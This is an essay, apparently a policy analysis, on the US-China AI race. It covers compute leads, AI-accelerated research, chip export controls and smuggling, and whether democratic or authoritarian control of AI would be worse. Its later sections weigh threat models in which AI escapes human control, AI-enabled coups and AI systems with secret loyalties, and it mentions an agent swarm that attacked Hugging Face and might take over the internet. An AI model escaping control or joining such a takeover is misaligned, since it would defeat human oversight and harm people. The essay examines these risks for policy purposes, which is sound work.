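A chip shortage could matter more as AI takes over AI research. Experiments already require chips, and AI systems that do the research need chips to run as well. Anthropic argues that a lead in compute therefore compounds, because it lets a developer find better methods, which produce better models, which in turn find better methods.

This has begun to happen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up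 other developers. The redactions make the estimate harder to check and the methods harder for rivals to copy.

To illustrate how the gap might grow, suppose A and B start with the same model, don't copy each other, and progress at a speed proportional to the square root of their compute. If B has one-eleventh of A's compute, A progresses 3.3 times as fast. If B's time horizon doubles once in a year, A's doubles 3.3 times, which puts A about five times ahead. If AI doubled the speed of research in both countries, A would end the year about 25 times ahead, even though it would still be progressing 3.3 times as fast as B.

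The square root is an assumption, and the true relationship may change over time. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the process into stages in which better AI provides more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. He thinks the twofold speed-up rules out the view that a lack of chips for experiments would prevent any large gain from extra labour. But a lack of chips could still limit gains later, and some methods may work only in training runs that need far more chips. Either would slow A as well as B, though B would probably reach the limit sooner.

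Tasks that compute doesn't easily solve may also slow progress in AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models improve fastest at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. If people still have to choose which research is worth doing, a state with better researchers could keep up with fewer chips.

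So far, the gap between American and Chinese models has not widened as the calculation implies, probably because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and papers. That could change if American companies kept their best models for internal research, because Chinese developers would then be copying public models that were already well behind the internal ones.

### Controlling the supply of chips

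Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them to China. RAND compares chips to production lines in a factory. A company with few lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make it in large numbers or try out many new designs. Even American developers spend only part of their compute on training their best models, so export controls do less to stop a single training run than to limit how widely a country can use the resulting model.

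Controls aimed only at training would therefore miss much of what matters for deployment, and Greenblatt argues that they also have to cover inference chips. The rules have often lagged. The first version let Nvidia sell slightly modified chips that helped DeepSeek's rise, and chips suited to inference kept reaching China for years.

The rules have since moved in both directions. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing export licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, having previously presumed it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The revision caps shipments of each chip model to China and Macau at half the number shipped to American customers. In April, the House Select Committee on the CCP, which favours tighter controls, reported that Beijing had approved purchases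 that could bring over 400,000 H200s to Chinese companies. Few of them seem to have arrived.

Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad. According to the committee, they have trained their best models in foreign data centres and used Chinese chips mainly for less demanding inference. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly arranged to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia. The old rules covered where chips went but not who used them remotely.

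On 19 November, BIS closed much of this gap. BIS (2026) said that the new rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the details:

- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China.
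- Compute is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s.
- Data centres that already provide more than this must get a licence within 90 days to continue.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, with an exception for American companies.

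ByteDance's reported 36,000 chips would exceed the limit more than a hundredfold. But 760 H100s have enough memory for about 40 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, and each copy could run several agents at once. The rule could therefore stop a Chinese company from training a frontier model abroad, but not a small government office from running one. The rule also formally removed an earlier export category for model weights, so chips are the main thing Washington still controls.

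### Smuggling

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*), and wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also described reports of Chinese developers using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

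Senators were especially interested in Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. According to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), Megaspeed's ownership moved to a new Singapore company three weeks after the United States blocked chip sales to companies with Chinese headquarters. Four days later, in November 2023, it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but it won a commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, yet it kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers.

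Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. McGuire, who supports strict controls, points out that Huang would not say how many chips had gone there. The hearing therefore confirmed that smuggling happens but did little to show how much it adds to China's compute.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Anthropic cites a case in which American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers. If each chip, with its share of the server, cost $40,000, $3 billion would buy 75,000 chips. That is enough to train a strong model or run a very large surveillance system, but would not bring China close to the American total of chips.

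The largest known leak involved chip dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of a processor) rather than smuggled finished chips. RAND reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about three million dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. Together, the dies gave China as much computing power as about a million H100s. Inspecting shipments would not have prevented this, because the order looked like an ordinary one from another customer.

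### What the controls cost

Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up China's chip industry in the longer term. Chinese chips made up 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. This change is partly a direct result of the controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, so it is weaker evidence of how many chips China can make. Chinese factories reportedly aim to raise production of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within one or two years. They still lack the most advanced machines for printing chips, and their substitute methods waste more of each wafer.

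Anthropic sees little evidence that China's efforts will threaten the American lead. It may be right for the next few years. The ban on the most advanced printing machines has held since 2019, and Chan also expects individual Chinese chips to remain well behind. However, China bought large amounts of less advanced equipment before the rules covered it. According to the House committee, sales to China by the leading foreign makers of such equipment came to $38 billion in 2024, including services. McGuire expects Congress to pass further restrictions by the end of the year, including a ban on exports of a widely used type of printing machine.

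Controls also reduce Nvidia's sales and make American suppliers seem less dependable to buyers in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, who now need licences because of what Chinese companies did there. The House committee replies that AI chips and the memory they use are scarce, so every chip sold to China leaves fewer for American users. This argument holds only while the shortage lasts.

### Weeks or decades?

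Anthropic says that when a new model brings a new military capability, such as better targeting or coordination of drone swarms, a regime "can put it onto the field in weeks, not years". Ding thinks it will take far longer. His research found that electricity changed armies gradually over decades, mainly through communication, transport and logistics rather than dramatic new weapons.

Ding also doubts that China would be unusually quick. For example, it has large cloud computing companies, but its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. He traces Anthropic's "weeks" to a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where armies have shortened the cycle of developing and testing weapons to weeks. He says much evidence suggests that people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones. An army at war may also change its habits much faster than one at peace.

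Some evidence from 2026 supports Anthropic's view. Anthropic reports that after the makers of Firefox got access to Mythos Preview, they fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. They already had engineers who could judge and repair bugs, so they could use the model's findings at once. A military hacking unit could probably do the same with flaws it wanted to exploit. METR's estimate of faster research at Anthropic also suggests that a skilled organisation can reorganise its work around AI within a year or so.

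Other evidence fits Ding's view better. Naam's figures suggest that even OpenAI and Google, which know their models best, get much less from them in everyday work than the tests imply. Three OpenAI engineers could change how they worked in a few months, but an army would have to make a similar change with hundreds of thousands of people, old equipment and rules about who may give orders. The Chinese army's purchases of DeepSeek models show that it wants AI quickly, but not that the systems work well in combat.

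Both timescales could be right for different tasks. Hacking and searching police files are done almost entirely on computers, in organisations that already do this work, so weeks or months seem plausible. Logistics, factories and most weapons require physical changes and retraining, which probably take years. Even for these, decades may be too long an estimate because AI, unlike electricity, can run on existing networks and help to plan its own introduction.

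An authoritarian state could therefore reach advanced deployment in domestic repression well before its army or economy had changed much. China already has the cameras, files and police, and would need only a small share of its chips for this.

The speed of adoption also affects whether chip controls are worthwhile. If AI will transform armies within three years, controls that keep China short of chips for those three years cover the period that matters, even if China builds a strong chip industry afterwards. If the transformation takes 20 years, China may have that industry in time to supply its army, and Washington will have lost much of its ability to restrict China's access to chips.

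## Would authoritarian control be worse than control by a democratic government?

Authoritarian control would probably be worse, mainly because a democracy has more ways to change course before its choices become permanent. But this advantage lasts only if elections, courts and the press survive the arrival of advanced AI, and it matters much less if AI is likely to escape the control of whoever builds it.

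### Who thinks the difference matters?

In its May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic argues that democracies have to lead in AI because the political system in which the most advanced AI first appears will shape the rules for using it. Its chief executive has since called for slower progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside each frontier company, an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the pace of progress, and then coordination with authoritarian governments to the extent that it can be verified.

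Amodei thinks democracies should slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes his warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei thinks Chinese developers would run alignment risks that American companies are working to prevent, and that if they got through those safely, China could dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it.

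Other people doubt that the winner's form of government matters much. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, an online post by someone who is neither American nor Chinese, asks why a foreigner should prefer the US government to the Chinese Communist Party. Some commenters cited America's free press and checks on power, while others expected China to share the wealth from AI more fairly.

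One reply also observed that hardly anyone gets to choose between the United States and China having advanced AI. A more realistic choice is whether China gets it three to six months after the United States or six to twelve months after. Someone could think Chinese control would be terrible and still doubt that a few extra months would matter much.

The main arguments for preferring democratic control rest on different assumptions:

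| Subject | What the argument assumes |
|---|---|
| Rulers' character | Authoritarian politics promotes more ruthless people, and their character would decide how they used AI |
| Moral progress | Values improve through open disagreement, and the best futures require values that few people hold today |
| Mistakes | Free countries reverse their errors sooner, and would still do so with advanced AI |
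| Minorities | How a government treats minorities predicts how it would treat anyone who had no power over it |
| Wealth | Rulers share more when they need votes |
| Conduct abroad | Governments that repress their own people are more dangerous to foreigners |

### The character of rulers

Authoritarian politics probably favours ruthlessness. Where losing power can mean prison or death, people who are unwilling to destroy their rivals are unlikely to reach the top. AI might weaken this selection, since someone who took power with its help would need more technical foresight and less skill at intrigue. But that person would still have chosen to take power from everyone else.

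Democracies sometimes elect dangerous people too, and they have more chances to do so because they change leaders more often. Suppose 20% of authoritarian leaders and 10% of democratic ones would make their power permanent if AI allowed it. Over 30 years, an autocracy with two leaders would have a 36% chance of getting at least one such leader, and a democracy with five would have a 41% chance. If courts, legislators and officials stopped 80% of attempts, the democracy's risk of a successful attempt would be about 10%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that limits on leaders protect a democracy more than voters' judgment of character does.

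### Moral progress

A regime that nobody could overthrow might not need to be very cruel. It could feed and house everyone, tolerate some criticism, and use AI planning to avoid disasters such as the Great Leap Forward. The average person might live fairly well. But secure dictatorships have rarely relaxed their control very far, and the freedom to criticise a government is worth less if criticism can never change it.

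Even a comfortable dictatorship might prevent people's values from improving because, as MacAskill points out, a dictator doesn't have to justify himself to opponents. Slavery and the exclusion of women from politics once seemed normal to most people, and they changed their minds partly because others were free to argue with them. Later generations may find something equally wrong with current values, for example in how people treat animals or would treat conscious AI systems.

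How much this loss matters depends on how much better the future could be. Suppose a comfortable future with today's values is worth 10, and one reached after much more moral progress is worth 100. If an open society has a 30% chance of reaching the better future and a dictatorship has a 5% chance, their expected values are 37 and 14.5. If the better future were worth only 12, the expected values would be 10.6 and 10.1. Someone who thinks the comfortable future is nearly as good as possible therefore has little reason to worry about stalled moral progress.

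The historical evidence links moral progress to open debate more than to elections. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, when only a small minority of its people could vote, but it had a parliament, newspapers and a large petition campaign. Autocrats have sometimes acted before democracies. A tsar freed Russia's serfs by decree in 1861, four years before the United States abolished slavery. Taiwan's history suggests that Chinese culture does not prevent moral progress, since Taiwan shares much of its heritage with the mainland, became a democracy in the 1990s, and in 2019 was the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage.

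Advanced AI could weaken the link between debate and progress. If AI systems became extremely persuasive, public argument might favour whoever had the best system, even if others had better reasons. A thoughtful dictator could also have AI advisers argue every side of a question. But he could still ignore them, so these possibilities give more reason to doubt democracies than to trust dictators.

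### Mistakes and minorities

Voters in a democracy can remove a government that refuses to admit a mistake, a power that nobody outside the party leadership has in China. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933, while China kept its one-child policy for about 35 years, long after demographers had begun to warn about an ageing population. Such examples are easy to cherry-pick, and China has also reversed course quickly, dropping most of its pandemic controls within weeks once protests had spread.

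In a reply to the online post, a commenter applies this to AI, predicting that Americans will get several opportunities to change direction before anything becomes permanent, and that their politics will shift quickly if AI transforms their economic position. The number of opportunities depends on how fast events move. Eight years would include four national elections, but 18 months would include one at most.

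China's treatment of the Uyghurs is the strongest evidence that authoritarian control would be worse for minorities. The authorities in Xinjiang are widely estimated to have held a million or more people in camps. Democracies have also imprisoned people for their ancestry. In 1942, the US government began interning about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, and in 1944 the Supreme Court upheld their exclusion from the west coast. Congress apologised and approved compensation in 1988.

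Elections alone give minorities little protection because the majority can outvote them, so minorities also depend on courts and individual rights. Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, says the United States has lost its protections against the "tyranny of the majority". For a minority, a democracy without these safeguards may be only slightly better than an autocracy.

A government's persecution of minorities today may be good evidence of how it behaves towards people who can neither threaten nor reward it. Once AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, nearly everyone could be in that position. This evidence would be relevant even if the future contains trillions of people and the persecution itself matters very little to the total.

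### Wealth

Some argue that China would share the wealth from AI more fairly than the United States, citing China's efforts to reduce inequality and the stagnant wages of American workers during decades of rising productivity. Another reply to the same post notes that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that in recessions he has preferred investing in strategic industries to giving consumers money.

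The Gulf monarchies may be a better guide than either country, because their income from oil and gas, like income from AI, requires few workers. Qatar gives its citizens generous benefits without needing their votes, but most of its residents are migrant workers, who get far less. So rulers can share wealth without elections, but they decide who receives it. A foreigner might not be much better off if the United States controlled AI, since foreigners cannot vote there either.

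A democratic government has a lasting reason to share wealth only while elections work. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of Amodei's January essay, argues that AI could remove the foundations of democracy by making people less necessary to the state. People would then rely on their votes to protect their incomes, but could not strike or refuse to serve if the government ignored an election result.

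### Conduct abroad

A government can be repressive at home and cautious abroad. China has not fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, whereas the United States has invaded Afghanistan and Iraq this century. The same review says the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others is presumably the United States.

These records are hard to compare, because for most of the period China was too weak to do what the United States did. It has since built up its navy, militarised islands in the South China Sea and refused to rule out taking Taiwan by force. A state's behaviour when it is clearly dominant may be more informative. Between 1945 and 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to subdue the Soviet Union. That is some evidence of restraint, but the United States had few bombs for most of that time and might not have won.

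Jeffrey Ding doubts that an advanced China would spread dictatorship. In ChinAI, he cites the Internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who point out that the Internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran. They see just as little reason to think that a Chinese-style Internet would make other governments repressive unless those governments already wanted to be. Autocracies and weak democracies were the most likely buyers of Chinese facial recognition, which fits their view. But imported tools may still help a government that already wants to repress people do it more effectively.

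A democracy's attempt to stay ahead can cause a war. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, a research group, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might attack Taiwan or disrupt American development before the advantage became permanent. The case for democratic control is therefore much weaker on conduct abroad than on moral progress or correcting mistakes.

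### What if a democracy does not stay democratic?

Whoever controlled advanced AI in a democracy might also be able to escape control by its elections and courts. The choice would then be between two small groups of people, and the kind of constitution each had started under would matter little. Researchers at Forethought think an AI-enabled coup could happen even in an established democracy, and that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the people most likely to attempt one.

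Recent events in the United States make this harder to dismiss. *US democracy score drops 24% in a single year*, a summary of the V-Dem project's findings for 2025, reports that the United States fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries on V-Dem's index of liberal democracy. V-Dem had never recorded such a fast decline in an established democracy. Legislative constraints on the US executive, as measured by V-Dem, fell to their lowest level in over 100 years, according to Democracy Without Borders. V-Dem reassesses elections only in years with a national vote, so these scores do not cover the November 2026 midterms, which its director had called a critical test.

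A democratic government might also fail to control its AI companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. If a company became more powerful than its government, having an elected president would not guarantee democratic control of AI.

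American institutions still make a takeover harder than it would be in China. A president who wanted AI systems loyal to no one else would need developers to build them. Those developers could sue, their staff could talk to journalists, and a rival party could campaign on the scandal. Forethought recommends that AI companies audit their systems for secret loyalties and share access to their best models with several institutions, so that no small group has sole access. A democracy could adopt both measures, but a dictator would have little reason to share his best systems with other institutions.

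Having several developers helps only if they can refuse independently. Suppose a plot needs three companies and each has a 50% chance of cooperating. If they decided separately, all three would cooperate 12.5% of the time. If one emergency order bound all of them and a single court ruling settled whether it was legal, the chance of all three cooperating could be close to 50%. Courts are also slow, so a ruling that took a year might come too late.

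A democracy also can't rely on companies' own principles. Amodei calls domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda by AI entirely illegitimate, but finds it harder to draw a line on autonomous weapons because democracies may need them for defence. The Decoder reports that critics point to Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with Palantir, whose software helps the American immigration authorities track migrants. The contract doesn't prove that Anthropic has broken its principles, but a law against such uses would bind every company, whoever ran it.

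The chance that a democratic government turns into a dictatorship reduces the advantage of democratic control but may not remove it. Let *c* be the chance that a democratic winner becomes a dictatorship, and *r* the chance that an authoritarian winner later becomes an open society, as South Korea and Taiwan did. The democratic winner is more likely to end up as an open society whenever 1 − *c* is greater than *r*. If *r* is 10%, this holds until *c* reaches 90%.

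This assumes that a dictator who seized power in a democracy would be no worse than an established authoritarian government. He might be worse, because he might need more force to subdue a population used to freedom. In that case, a lower chance of capture would be enough to cancel the advantage of democratic control.

### Four cases

How much it matters who wins the AI race also depends on how likely AI is to escape everyone's control and how likely the winner is to dominate the world. If AI escapes control, the winner's values may never take effect. If the winner doesn't dominate, an authoritarian government will mostly affect its own people.

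An example shows how these estimates affect the decision to race. Suppose a world dominated by a democracy is worth 100, one dominated by an authoritarian state 50, one that nobody dominates 80, and one in which AI has escaped 0. Suppose also that, if a state comes to dominate, racing harder raises the chance that it is a democracy from 60% to 80%. The last column of the table gives the largest increase in the risk of escape that would be worth accepting in return.

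| Chance that AI escapes | Chance that the winner dominates if AI stays under control | What matters most | Largest acceptable increase in the risk of escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (10%) | High (80%) | Which government wins, and whether it stays democratic | 8.2 percentage points |
| Low (10%) | Low (10%) | Repression within each country, and avoiding war between them | 1.1 points |
| High (70%) | High (80%) | Making AI controllable before anyone wins | 2.7 points |
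| High (70%) | Low (10%) | Preventing accidents anywhere, with rivals' help | 0.4 points |

In the top row, a world in which AI stays under control is worth 80 on average without the race and 88 with it. Without the race, the chance of keeping control is 90%, so the overall value is 0.9 × 80 = 72. With the race, the overall value is at least 72 as long as the chance of keeping control is at least 72/88, or 81.8%. The risk of escape can therefore rise from 10% to 18.2% before the race lowers the overall value.

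The case for a democratic lead in AI is strong when the technology is likely to stay under control and the winner of the race is likely to dominate. Even then, a democracy would be making a mistake if it won by giving one president or company unchecked control of the technology, because that would bring about much of what the race was meant to prevent.

If governments are likely to control advanced AI but unlikely to dominate other countries with it, the difference between authoritarian and democratic control matters a great deal to the people living under those governments and less to everyone else. Bauschard, discussing what it means to lead in AI, argues that the United States might have the best model while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals, and that neither advantage would let one country conquer the other unless it created a specific military gap. Democracies could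 then concentrate on defence and on helping people resist repression without trying to stay ahead at everything.

If AI is likely to escape and could then dominate the world, a democratic victory offers little protection. Which country leads still matters to the extent that one would be more careful, and authoritarian states are probably somewhat more likely to deploy a misaligned system. But even a large difference in care might not justify a race. In the example, racing would do more harm than good if it raised the risk of escape from 70% to 75%.

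If AI systems are likely to escape human control but no state or AI system could easily dominate, the main danger is repeated accidents that cross borders. Rivals would then gain from sharing warnings and methods of testing, even if they distrusted each other's politics. Washington and Beijing have agreed to new talks called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

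The two estimates are probably connected, because an AI system powerful enough to let one country dominate the world would also be very hard to control. Bauschard accuses Amodei of missing this connection by warning that AI could escape human control, yet assuming in China's case that it will remain an obedient tool of the state. The criticism is partly unfair, since the passage Bauschard quotes covers both possibilities. But Amodei does seem to trust American companies more than their record justifies. In the same essay, he says every frontier company should act as if it had caused the attack on Hugging Face, and worries that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. If he is right about that, an American lead offers much less reliable protection than his warning about China implies.
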